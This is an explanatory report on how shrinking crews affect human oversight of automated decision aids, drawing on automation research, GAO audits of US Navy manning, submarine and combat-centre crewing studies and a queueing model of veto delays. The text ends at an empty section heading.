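# Crew Reduction and Human Oversight of AI Decision Aids

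## What a crew does and what changes when it shrinks

Crew reduction means assigning fewer people to a task, or keeping the same number of people and giving them much more work. Armed forces and airlines often pair it with decision aids, which are programs that detect, classify, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. Examples include a radar console that labels an approaching aircraft hostile and proposes a missile, and a cockpit computer that proposes the next point on a route. Employers still expect the remaining crew to notice when the machine is wrong and to stop it. Their chance of doing so depends on how busy they are, how long they have been watching, what evidence they can see and whether anyone else is in the room. It also depends on the aid, since a good one can give two people time and information that five people without it never had.

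### From operator to supervisor

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. The person is rarely removed altogether, but their job changes. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes that change in air defence. Gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Missiles were too expensive to use this way, so someone had to choose the unit best placed to fire one or two at each target. A later command system, Missile Minder, recommended which weapons to use against which threats. Patriot, a missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, has such decision logic built into the weapon itself,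 and its crew can let the computer run the engagement while they watch.

In this kind of work, which engineers call supervisory control, a person monitors and corrects an automated process instead of doing the task by hand. The idea came from space flight. A controller on Earth cannot steer a distant craft moment by moment when signals take minutes or hours to arrive, so the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between the ground and the on-board computer. In Sheridan's account, the human supervisor still plans, instructs and monitors the computer, intervenes, and learns from the result. Hawley and colleagues see no other way to run modern air defence, because threats approach too fast and the work is too complex for people alone. Patriot crews stopped ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars with the system in fully automatic mode, but the system also misclassified friendly aircraft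 and shot them down.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that designers can automate into four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. On a warship, a radar gathers information, one program analyses it and labels a track hostile, another selects a weapon, and an automatic launcher fires it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a crew may rely on software for its whole picture of the sky and still decide for itself when to fire.

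More automation at one stage can reduce the operator's workload but also hide information. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report early reactions from military personnel to two displays for matching missiles to missions. One display gave detailed, lightly filtered data, and users generally agreed that it made their workload excessive. The other used a search algorithm to narrow the options and showed them graphically, but its users felt they no longer had enough detail to understand the problem.

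The four functions are more useful as a vocabulary than for predicting what operators will do. Replying to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where outcomes depend on more than information processing.

The arrangement at the last step matters most for the human veto. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person stops it in time. These are neighbouring steps on a ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Patriot's semi-automatic mode works by consent and its automatic mode by exception. If the operator is distracted, management by consent holds up the launch, which is safe if the recommendation was wrong but dangerous if a real missile is on its way. Management by exception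 lets the launch go ahead. This makes it attractive when time is short or one person has many decisions to make, but a person is also least able to use a veto under those conditions.

### Attention and its limits

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. A controller who handles six aircraft easily in clear weather may struggle with the same six in a storm. Utilisation is a simpler measure, the share of available time in which an operator is busy, so thirty minutes of work in an hour is 50 per cent. An operator with low utilisation over an hour may still have had two minutes in which four things needed doing at once. Cummings and colleagues use the Yerkes–Dodson law from psychology to describe how load affects performance, which is best at a moderate load and declines when the load is higher or lower. The best load depends on the task, the pace,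 the training and the level of automation, so headcount alone does not show whether a crew has too much or too little to do.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot sees the fuel gauge dropping, realises that a tank is leaking and works out that the destination is now out of reach. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare events as a watch goes on. A radar operator might spot a faint contact in the first ten minutes and miss an identical one an hour later. Hawley and colleagues put the limit of effective attention at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people, when little happens on the source they are watching.

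Automation bias is relying on an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, where trust in a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The bias produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a fatal 2016 crash, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. Cummings and colleagues describe a 1995 case in which the captain of an airliner approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted the flight computer's first suggestion for the next waypoint, which was 132 miles from the city. The aircraft swung wide to the east, although the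 crew knew the approach should be straight, and soon hit a mountain. All but four of those aboard died.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) presents the classic argument that automation makes the remaining human work harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, along with the duty to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be less skilled and busier. Monitoring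 poses a more basic problem. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge calls such monitoring "an impossible task". The most successful systems, because they seldom need help, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

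Bainbridge did not argue for a return to manual control, and the same paper cites flight-simulator experiments in which people did better by hand when they had one thing to control but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. Bainbridge infers that aids are most useful when workload is high, which is a reason to give a small, busy crew a good aid. But a review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing the ironies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the ground that overseeing wears down the abilities it requires. Hawley and colleagues add that automation gives crew members fewer reasons to talk to one another, so their coordination may be rusty when they need it.

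### Three ways for a crew to shrink

The simplest way to reduce a crew is to remove a post, as when an airline flies with one pilot instead of two. The software or the remaining crew then does the work of that post, or no one does.

An organisation can also give one person more machines to supervise. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. With 16, performance and situation awareness fell significantly, whether the pace of events was slow or fast. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues warn that these results are narrow, so 16 should not be treated as a general limit. The existence of a limit is more informative than the number, because nobody in these studies was steering anything by hand.

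In the third form, the number of staff stays the same while the number of recommendations multiplies. This form is easy to miss because no posts are cut, and it is the one to watch for in AI targeting systems such as the US military's Maven.

All three can be roughly compared by review time per recommendation, which is the staff time available for checking divided by the number of recommendations. If two analysts can each spend sixty minutes of a shift on checking and the aid produces 40 recommendations, each recommendation gets three minutes. Removing one analyst reduces that to ninety seconds, and so does keeping both analysts while the aid produces 80 recommendations. In the second case, though, the analysts can still question each other. The figure is also an average, so someone who supervises a dozen vehicles may have ample time over the whole shift but none in the minute when three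 of them need a decision at once. It also doesn't account for the quality of the aid. Ninety seconds with software that lays the evidence out clearly may be more useful than three minutes of searching.

### What a veto requires

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as the deliberate work of monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. They warn that a poor arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. By contrast, people have an effective veto when there is a real chance that they will notice a wrong recommendation and reject it before it takes effect.

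For such a veto to work, the person must look at the recommendation, recognise the error, have time to act, and have both the authority and the willingness to act. Small failure rates compound across these four conditions. If each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the veto works about 66 per cent of the time. If each holds 80 per cent of the time, the veto works about 41 per cent of the time.

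Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew a similar list from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (a way to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Recognising the error falls under epistemic access, authority under causal power, willingness under fitting intentions and looking under self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives not being tired or drunk as an example of self-control, and Sterz and colleagues also include keeping one's attention on a dull job. They do not list time separately, though a veto window too short to use comes close to what they call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. This section lists time separately because crew size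 affects it so directly.

In an invented case, two soldiers guard an airfield against drones with a decision aid that classifies objects in the air and fires on those it labels hostile unless somebody stops it. A private watches the screen and a sergeant handles the radio. One night the aid labels a medical helicopter a hostile drone, and the gun will fire in forty seconds. The private sees the label, and the sergeant remembers a call announcing the helicopter and orders a halt.

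Without the sergeant, the private may be on the radio when the label appears and fail to look at it. The private may also have missed the call about the helicopter while busy with the screen, in which case looking would no longer expose the error. Two people could ring the control tower and study the track at the same time, but the private has to do one after the other within the same forty seconds. A private alone at night may also hesitate to overrule a system that has been right all week.

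The sergeant's presence would not have guaranteed a correct decision. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings and colleagues recount that the second pilot had backed the first pilot's identification even though he was unsure of it.

A better aid could fix much of what went wrong at the airfield. An alarm that sounds only before the gun is due to fire would make the private look back at the screen. A flight plan shown beside the label would reveal that the two conflict, and a sensor with a longer range might give the private three minutes instead of forty seconds. Sterz and colleagues describe a design that also saves attention. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the software acts alone; otherwise, it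 asks a person to pick. On some tasks, people who choose from such a set are more accurate, but nobody reviews the cases in which the single answer is wrong. Authority is harder to supply by design, because the private's superiors have to give permission to refuse and some assurance that a mistaken refusal will not end a career.

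## How the US Navy cut crews and then restored them

Between 2001 and 2009 the US Navy cut its stated requirement for enlisted sailors on cruisers and destroyers by about 20 per cent, largely through a programme called optimal manning. In 2010 it concluded that the programme had harmed its ships and began restoring crews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported on Navy crews for more than two decades, mostly on repairs, guard duty, training and sleep. Its reports seldom mention anyone checking a machine's recommendation. But the sailors who supervise a warship's radars and weapons also make repairs, stand guard and train, and this work affects how alert they are at the console.

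### How the Navy sets a crew size

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes four steps in crewing a ship. Analysts go aboard and estimate the hours of work the ship requires each week. A computer model turns those hours into required posts. The Navy then decides how many of those posts it can pay for, and finally looks for sailors to fill them, usually finding fewer than it has funded. A ship therefore has three crew sizes: required, funded and filled.

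The model adds allowances to the estimated hours and divides the total by the hours one sailor can work in a standard week. Until 2002 that week was 67 hours. A productivity allowance of 20 per cent covered fatigue and interruptions, and a separate allowance of 30 per cent covered getting tools out and putting them away. In February 2002 the Navy raised the week to 70 hours, cut the productivity allowance to between 2 and 8 per cent and halved the allowance for tools.

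Suppose a ship needs 1,000 hours of repairs a week, ignoring the tools allowance. With a 20 per cent productivity allowance, that becomes 1,200 hours, or 18 sailors working 67 hours each. Cutting the allowance to 5 per cent and lengthening the week to 70 hours reduces the requirement to 1,050 hours, or 15 sailors, which is three fewer for the same repairs.

The estimate of hours can be wrong as well. The analysts counted only work at sea because the Navy assumed, without ever testing it, that crews were busier there than in port. Crews on the 11 ships GAO visited consistently said their work in port was growing. Stricter antiterrorism rules had added guard duty, and crews had taken on more repairs as repair shops ashore shrank. Fewer people were aboard to do this work because some sailors were on leave, on courses or on loan to other ships.

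Training suffered from cuts to both coursework and crews. In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs that they worked through aboard ship. Officials said this saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the 11 ships told GAO that people who had trained on computers needed more teaching on the job, and that smaller crews had fewer people to teach them.

### Optimal manning

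The programme began in October 2001 with trials on the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius. Analysts studied individual jobs to check that the ships could cut certain posts without losing capabilities. The Navy then combined several watch stations into one and stopped posting port and starboard lookouts in typical conditions at sea. In March 2004 it extended the changes to its other cruisers and destroyers.

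The Navy had much less evidence for the new settings in the model. Navy officials told GAO that they had changed the standards to reduce required posts to the number already funded, since ships had long managed with fewer people than the model required. They also cited a 2001 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, but it covered a single ship, and the Center had said that the Navy should not use it to lengthen the workweek on other ships. The Naval Audit Service found in 2005 that the changes lacked verifiable analysis. The Navy replied that it had requested money for a proper study, but five years later GAO found no sign of one.

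GAO's averages for enlisted sailors per ship show the effect. The last row divides the sailors assigned by the posts required.

| | Cruiser, 2001 | Cruiser, 2009 | Destroyer, 2001 | Destroyer, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Funded | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Assigned | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |
| Assigned as a share of required | 89% | 97% | 90% | 93% |

Crews shrank by about 16 per cent across both classes. The average destroyer lost 50 sailors, yet on paper it was better staffed in 2009 than in 2001 because the required crew size had fallen faster than the actual crew size.

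In 2010 it was hard to tell how much the crew cuts had harmed the ships. Sailors told GAO that destroyers could once take on supplies at two stations at once but could now manage only one, which prolonged a dangerous manoeuvre in which two ships sail side by side. They also said that crews could no longer prepare for major inspections without outside help. That help may have hidden some of the decline. Inspectors judged one cruiser or destroyer unfit for sustained combat between 2003 and 2007, then three in 2008 and three in 2009. GAO would not call this a trend because there were only 9 to 17 inspections a year, and it found no trend in serious accidents either.

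### Putting people back

The Navy itself found in 2010 that optimal manning had done harm, and GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) examined the programme's effect on costs. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, reported how average annual costs per ship changed between the start of optimal manning and 2015. On destroyers, personnel costs fell by $0.6 million while maintenance costs rose by $9.3 million. On aircraft carriers, personnel costs fell by $14.6 million and maintenance costs rose by $41 million.

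These figures are weaker evidence against small crews than they appear. By 2015 the Navy had partly restored crew sizes, which makes the personnel savings look smaller. Navy officials attributed the extra maintenance to both longer deployments and smaller crews, and GAO did not separate the two causes. Costs also kept rising for most ship classes after the programme ended. Pendleton nevertheless told the Senate that ships had deteriorated with fewer sailors to maintain them, and that this had contributed to the higher costs. That is plausible, since small repairs at sea prevent large ones in a shipyard, but GAO had not measured how much of the increase was due to this deterioration.

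The Navy kept the 70-hour work week when it restored crews. In 2014 a Navy study found that sailors were doing 90 hours of productive work a week and were on duty for 108 hours, against an allotted 81. That left them about eight and a half hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. If all that work was necessary, the Navy would have needed nearly 29 per cent more people to do it in 70-hour weeks.

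The Navy revised its workload rules in January 2019 and made work in port a main factor in setting crew sizes. Its new calculations added 32 required posts to each Arleigh Burke destroyer, an increase of about 10 per cent, and 27 to each cruiser.

Crews also grew on ships that the Navy had designed for small crews. According to GAO, the littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters, was meant to save money by carrying fewer sailors and relying on shore-based maintenance support. The Navy first planned a core crew of 40, then raised it to 50. In 2016 it decided to combine the core crew with the specialists who run the ship's mission equipment, for a total of about 70. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) records a goal of crewing the destroyer that became the Zumwalt with 60 to 70 per cent fewer people than the previous class. The eventual design called for about 175 people, including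 aviators, a reduction closer to half.

### The collisions of 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven of its sailors died. In August USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Two Navy reviews identified overwork, fatigue and inadequate training as contributing factors, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021). The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, also cited fatigue. On both ships, sailors on the bridge had slept little or not at all the night before, which impaired their situational awareness and ability to react. The Navy had no programme to ensure crews rested.

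The training problem went beyond these two crews. Both ships were based in Japan, where cruisers and destroyers had no training periods in their schedules. Ships based in the United States spent 26 per cent of their planned time on training. Pendleton reported that 37 per cent of the Japan-based crews' warfare certifications had expired by June 2017, up from 7 per cent in January 2015. The expired certifications included seamanship. The Navy was keeping about 100 ships deployed from a fleet that had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, and it made time for the extra days at sea partly by cutting training and maintenance.

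On the McCain, the steering controls added to the confusion. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed controls at the next console. During the change, the crew unintentionally transferred the steering to that console too. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although it was working from the other console. The sailors then slowed only one propeller, which helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. The Safety Board blamed insufficient training and poor bridge procedures, which it traced to weak Navy oversight. It also found that the crew was running the steering system in a backup mode that let a sailor at one console take control without the agreement of the sailor at the other.

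The trouble started when the captain split one sailor's job between two, so more people on the bridge would not have fixed it. By then, the Navy had also been restoring crews for seven years. Crew size still mattered, though less directly. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024), an audit of the Navy's crewing data, lists crewing shortfalls among the causes of the collisions, and understaffed crews work longer hours, sleep less and have less time to train. Investigators did not treat crew size as the sole cause.

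### Lost sleep and uncounted posts

After the collisions, the Navy told captains to schedule watches so that sailors slept at the same time each day, and to aim for at least seven hours of sleep and at most twelve hours of work. In 2020 GAO surveyed officers who had recently stood key watches at sea. Well over 80 per cent had the new schedules, but only 14 per cent slept seven hours or more, and 67 per cent slept five or less. The ships had rearranged the watches without removing the rest of the work, and 88 per cent of the officers said their ships did not hold workdays to twelve hours. About two thirds said they sometimes or often had trouble staying alert and focused.

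The survey is based on 143 officers and has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. A Navy survey with more than 10,000 responses found a similar average of 5.4 hours of sleep, though the Navy did not draw a representative sample. According to Navy policy, a sailor's performance drops rapidly to 75 per cent of normal or less after 18 hours awake.

The same GAO report found that the Navy had been understating its shortage of sailors. Until February 2021, the Navy compared the number aboard with funded posts and ignored required posts it had not funded. In September 2020, enlisted crews filled about 93 per cent of funded posts but only 85 per cent of required ones, so the Navy's count missed about half the shortage.

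The shortfall against required posts had grown from 8 per cent in October 2016 to 15 per cent. The average requirement per ship rose from about 557 enlisted sailors to 588 as the Navy began to count work it had missed, while the average number aboard fell from roughly 515 to 500. About two thirds of the increase in the shortfall therefore came from higher requirements and a third from smaller crews, although the mix of ships also changed a little.

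A count of sailors can also hide a lack of experience. GAO's 2024 audit found that the Navy's rules let some junior sailors count as filling senior posts. This matters for supervising automated systems, because people often need to have seen many correct recommendations to recognise a wrong one. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024), a separate report on maintenance, reported that 63 per cent of the executive officers who responded, each second in command of a ship, found repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult with the sailors they had. Diana Maurer, a GAO director, said in GAO's *Sailor Shortages and Lack of Training May Leave Navy Ships in Disrepair* (2024) that ships had five sailors for every six posts, and fewer still available on a given day.

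Staffing has improved since. The Navy missed its 2023 target for enlisted recruits by more than 7,450 (Correll, 2023, *Navy misses active duty, reserve recruiting goals for 2023*), but in the 2026 fiscal year it passed a target of 45,000 (Ceder, 2026, *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors*). Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told the Senate in May 2026 that it had 4,634 more sailors at sea and had filled 88.2 per cent of posts there (*On the Posture of the United States Navy*, 2026). Even so, nearly one post in eight was empty, and a count of filled posts does not show whether the people in them have the right experience. As of May 2026, the Navy had not shown GAO that it had dropped the rule about junior sailors.

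The work on fatigue is also unfinished. According to updates to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), the Navy has put one office in charge of the problem and expects to have a plan for funding and carrying out a solution by September 2027. The Navy projects that it will need 3,000 to 10,000 more people over the next 30 years if it plans by required posts instead of funded ones. Meanwhile, crews are spending longer at sea, which may wear out even those that could cope with a deployment of the planned length. Nieberg and Roza (2026) reported in November, in *Acting Navy Secretary says longer deployments are ‘because’ there aren’t enough ships*, that deployments during a war with Iran were averaging closer to a year than to the Navy's goal of seven months.

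### The case for lean crews

GAO's 2003 report put operating and support at about 65 per cent of a ship's lifetime cost and personnel at about half of that, so personnel account for roughly a third of the total. GAO estimated that the planned cut in the Zumwalt's crew could save $18 billion over the life of 32 ships, or more than $550 million per ship. The Navy built only three, so it could never achieve most of that saving. Planners keep returning to crew size because the potential savings are so large, and money spent on salaries cannot buy ships, spare parts or better sensors.

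In 2003, GAO was pressing for smaller crews. It studied four new ship programmes and criticised the Navy because only one had set an ambitious crew-reduction target. This is consistent with its later criticism of optimal manning, which took people off ships designed for larger crews. On a new ship, designers can examine every task and assign it to a person, software or a machine, whichever costs least. They can also make the remaining work less tiring and less prone to error. GAO cited an estimate that human error causes 80 per cent of ship accidents, although that estimate leaves out the accidents people prevent.

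Another argument for smaller crews is safety, since a ship with 150 people aboard puts fewer lives at risk than one with 300, and an uncrewed vessel puts no crew at risk. Seck (2026) reports in *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says* that in September 2026 a leader of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, urged the Navy to give up crewed programmes in favour of a more modern fleet. Recruiting is another reason for small crews. When the Navy cannot find enough sailors, it may do better with a ship that works properly with 150 people than with one that needs 300 and has 250. A smaller crew is also cheaper to train well.

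These are good arguments for removing work from ships, but they support removing people only to the extent that the work is gone. A smaller crew has less room for error if the estimate of the remaining work is wrong. When each sailor covers several jobs, one illness leaves several jobs uncovered.

### Why the savings come first

When the Navy removes a post, it saves the salary immediately. It may have to pay a shipyard to do the sailor's work years later, or other sailors may do it by working longer hours, which never show up in a budget. An official can therefore report the saving accurately while others deal with the bill or the extra work.

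The way the Navy buys ships makes this worse. GAO reported that by the time a programme is ready for detailed development, decisions about design, quantity and schedule have fixed roughly 85 per cent of the ship's lifetime cost, although the Navy has spent less than 10 per cent of it. Planners must therefore estimate the crew size before any sailor has worked aboard. GAO also found that tight budgets encouraged managers to reuse older equipment and spend less on labour-saving technology. A programme can then keep its small-crew target but lose the machinery that would have made it realistic. Pendleton observed in GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017) that crews tend to grow as the Navy gains experience with a new ship.

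Savings are also easier to measure than performance. When the Navy moved its officer training onto computers, it could state how much money and time it had saved, but GAO found that the Navy had no good measure of how well the trainees then did their jobs. It would be safer to install the new equipment, measure the work that remains at sea and in port, and only then remove posts. The 2001 trials did part of this, for work at sea.

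### What lost slack means for oversight

Slack is time and staff beyond what the planned work requires. The Navy's model counts hours on watch as work, so even a crew with little slack can have someone at every console. But its operators get less sleep and less practice at handling failures, and no experienced colleague is free to come over and look at a strange contact. If a decision aid wrongly labels that contact hostile, a tired and inexperienced operator is more likely to miss the signs of the error.

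Combining watch stations is also a problem because alerts that once reached several people now reach one. Cutting lookouts removes a check that doesn't depend on the ship's electronics. Radar detects much more than a sailor with binoculars can see, but the sailor may notice a vessel that the radar operator has overlooked or the software has misidentified.

GAO measured hours, posts and repairs but did not test how often tired sailors accepted bad recommendations, so the effect on the veto is an inference. Experiments with smaller control-room teams can examine it more directly. Software that takes over routine plotting and record-keeping may also give an operator an extra hour in each watch to examine doubtful contacts, practise for failures or help a colleague. But if the Navy removes posts to match the time saved, the crew has no more time to check the software than it had before.

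## What happens to workload when fewer people share it

When a crew shrinks and its work does not, each remaining person is busier and new items wait longer for attention. The wait grows much faster than the workload. Under management by exception, the machine acts on a recommendation unless someone vetoes it, so with longer waits it may act before anyone has opened the recommendation.

### Why delay grows faster than workload

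To find an operator's utilisation, multiply the number of items that arrive in an hour by the time each one takes. Twelve recommendations at two minutes each fill 24 minutes of the hour, so utilisation, or u, is 0.4. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the operator reaches a new item is:

mean wait = u / (1 − u) × handling time

The average wait equals one handling time at a utilisation of 0.5, four at 0.8 and nine at 0.9. At a utilisation of 1, the backlog grows without limit. The wait rises steeply because work arrives unevenly, and an operator who falls behind in a busy spell can catch up only in idle time. An operator who is busy 90 per cent of the time has a quarter as much idle time as one who is busy 60 per cent of the time.

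Suppose two operators each handle 12 recommendations an hour, spending two minutes on each. A new recommendation waits 1.3 minutes on average. If one operator leaves and the other takes all 24, the remaining operator is busy 80% of the time instead of 40%, but the average wait rises sixfold, to 8 minutes. An aid that cuts handling time to 1.5 minutes lowers the operator's busy time to 60% and the wait to 2.25 minutes, which is still longer than with two operators and no aid. To restore the original wait, the aid would have to cut handling time to about 77 seconds.

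| | Utilisation | Average wait | Share waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators, 12 items each, 2 minutes per item | 0.4 | 1.3 minutes | 9% |
| One operator, 24 items, 2 minutes per item | 0.8 | 8 minutes | 49% |
| One operator with an aid, 24 items, 1.5 minutes per item | 0.6 | 2.25 minutes | 16% |

The last column comes from the same model. If the machine acts after five minutes unless someone stops it, the single operator without an aid would fail to open about half of the recommendations before the machine acted on them.

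The model assumes that items arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary widely around their average. The operator is assumed to take items one at a time in order of arrival, without skipping any, speeding up or tiring. If every item took the same time, the average waits would be half as long. If items came in clusters, as aircraft do in a raid, the waits would be longer. The example gives each of the two operators a separate list. If they shared one list and whoever was free took the next item, the average wait would be about 23 seconds, so the example understates the benefit of a second operator.

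Real operators also change how they work when they fall behind. They may take urgent items first, which helps. They may also skip items or check them less carefully, which keeps the wait short, so the queue looks healthy even though the checking has got worse.

### Seven submariners instead of nine

In *Better Together?*, Stanton and Roberts recorded how a team of nine serving Royal Navy submariners coped with losing two members. On current British submarines, sonar operators work in a separate sound room. Their findings pass through two supervisors to analysts in the control room, who estimate the position, course and speed of each nearby vessel. The researchers built a simulator that put everyone in one room, with the sonar operators beside the analysts. The team worked there first at full strength, then without one of its two sonar operators and one of its two analysts. Months earlier,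 the researchers had tested almost the same team in the old two-room layout. Apart from the layout, they kept the simulator the same, and they added no AI.

Each version of the team went through six scenarios of about 45 minutes each, one easy and one hard for each of three missions: returning to periscope depth, working close inshore, and tracking another vessel while submerged. The hard scenarios had more vessels, which behaved in more complicated ways. The researchers counted messages and completed tasks. The table adds up their task counts for the hard scenarios. Some totals differ from the printed ones because the printed totals do not always match the rows above them.

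| Tasks completed under high demand | Nine people, two rooms | Nine people, one room | Seven people, one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to periscope depth | 50 | 77 | 44 |
| Tracking while submerged | 80 | 108 | 65 |
| Working inshore | 88 | 94 | 95 |

In the shared room, losing two people cut completed tasks by about 40 per cent in two of the three hard scenarios and by 3 to 19 per cent in the easy versions. Under high demand, the loss hardly affected the inshore team, probably because it relied more on the periscope, which still had its own operator. The effect of losing a post therefore depended on whether the mission needed the missing people's work.

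The smaller team cut some tasks more than others. In the hard tracking scenario, seven people produced eight new estimates of other vessels' movements, the same number as nine people had. But they refined existing estimates only 3 times instead of 19, and made only 5 checks, instead of 12, that bearing data had arrived. An estimate goes out of date when the other vessel turns, so refining it is a form of checking. Refining is also easy to skip, because the old estimate stays on the screen and looks no different. But the evidence for this pattern is thin. In the old layout, nine people had refined estimates only four times in the same scenario, so the smaller team mostly lost an improvement that had come with the shared room.

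Doing fewer tasks may also have been sensible. The mission was to follow one vessel, and a submerged submarine does not always need a complete picture of the surface. Stanton and Roberts think senior members of the smaller team took more control under high demand and directed attention to fewer contacts. The submarine also changed course more often on its way to periscope depth, perhaps to avoid crowds of ships that the team could not fully analyse. A crew defending a fixed site against a raid cannot reduce its workload in this way.

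The study covered one team, which ruled out statistical inference, and a count of tasks is a poor measure of their quality. Two companion studies with ten teams each had different results. In *Block off* (2020), which used the return to periscope depth, reduced crews shed tasks when demand was high. In *The effects of team co-location and reduced crewing on team communication characteristics* (2019), Roberts, Stanton and colleagues used the tracking mission and found that teams in the shared room completed significantly more tasks than teams in the old layout, even with a reduced crew. A better room can therefore make up for some lost posts, at least in the amount of work done. In both papers, the researchers call for objective measures of performance, since a team can complete more tasks and still have the wrong picture of the situation.

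### Half the team in the combat information centre

In the late 1990s, the US Navy's Manning Affordability Initiative tested a more ambitious idea. It set out to halve the air-defence team in a warship's combat information centre, where the crew tracks threats and directs weapons, and give the smaller team much better tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Advanced Technology on Manning Combat Information Centers*, Martin, Campbell and Cannon-Bowers estimate that removing 23 people from each of 32 planned destroyers would save $1.3 billion in direct costs over 35 years. They also reject simply cutting crews, because crews were already overworked.

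The project's main product was the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a console with several touch screens and software that identified aircraft and helped operators prepare reports, warnings and orders. *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations* (Osga, 2003) describes how operators increasingly reviewed and approved drafts instead of preparing each message by hand.

Researchers tested the console with experienced Navy personnel. Eight crews of nine used their existing Aegis equipment, the Navy's standard air-defence system, on ships in port or at training sites. Eight crews of five used the new consoles in a laboratory, six with a basic version and two with the full set of aids. One member of each crew directed friendly fighters. Freeman, Pharmer and colleagues (2002) leave that person out in *Complementary Methods of Modeling Team Performance*, so they describe teams of eight and four. All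 the crews faced the same scenario, an easy hour followed by a hard one. Observers recorded how quickly and accurately the crews dealt with 25 selected aircraft.

The smaller crews did as well or better. One aircraft gradually showed signs of hostile intent and then attacked. All eight smaller crews noticed the changes in its movements and questioned or warned it. Of the eight larger crews, only one noticed the changes and only two questioned or warned the aircraft. Seven of the larger crews still engaged the incoming missile, but they reacted late and had less time to recover from a mistake. The smaller crews also missed fewer reports of new aircraft, and their results varied less from crew to crew.

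This is good evidence that fewer people with better equipment can outperform more people with worse equipment. It doesn't show the effect of cutting the crew, because the equipment changed at the same time. Nobody tested five people on the old consoles or nine on the new ones, and the nine might have done better still. The larger crews' results varied so much that Osga calculated that statistical tests would require more than 20 teams. The expert observers also knew which equipment each crew was using, and they rated the two groups about a year apart.

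The measures covered speed, missed tasks, awareness of threats and workload, but the published results do not show how often crews caught a wrong automatic identification. *Verifying and Validating the Aegis Air Defense Warfare Human Performance Model* (Brockett, Scott-Nash and Pharmer) says that crews still had to confirm each identification mentally but treats the effort as negligible. A negligible check makes the console efficient when the software is right but gives the operator little chance to notice when it is wrong.

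Brockett and colleagues also compared workload in the two groups. Crew members rated their own workload, team leaders estimated each member's effort, and expert observers gave ratings every ten minutes.

| Who rated workload | Average per person, smaller crews compared with larger | Rise from easy to hard hour, larger crews | Rise from easy to hard hour, smaller crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew members | 12% lower | 11% | 23% |
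| Team leaders | 2% lower | 12% | 28% |
| Expert observers | 32% lower | 27% | 44% |

On average, members of the smaller crews had less to do, but their workload rose more steeply when the scenario became harder. Even in the hard hour, crew members and observers rated workload lower in the smaller crews, while team leaders rated it 4 per cent higher. At the levels tested, the new equipment therefore more than made up for the lost people or came close to making up for them, depending on who rated the workload. The steeper rise is a reason to test small crews on still harder scenarios before relying on them in a major attack.

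### What the computer models add

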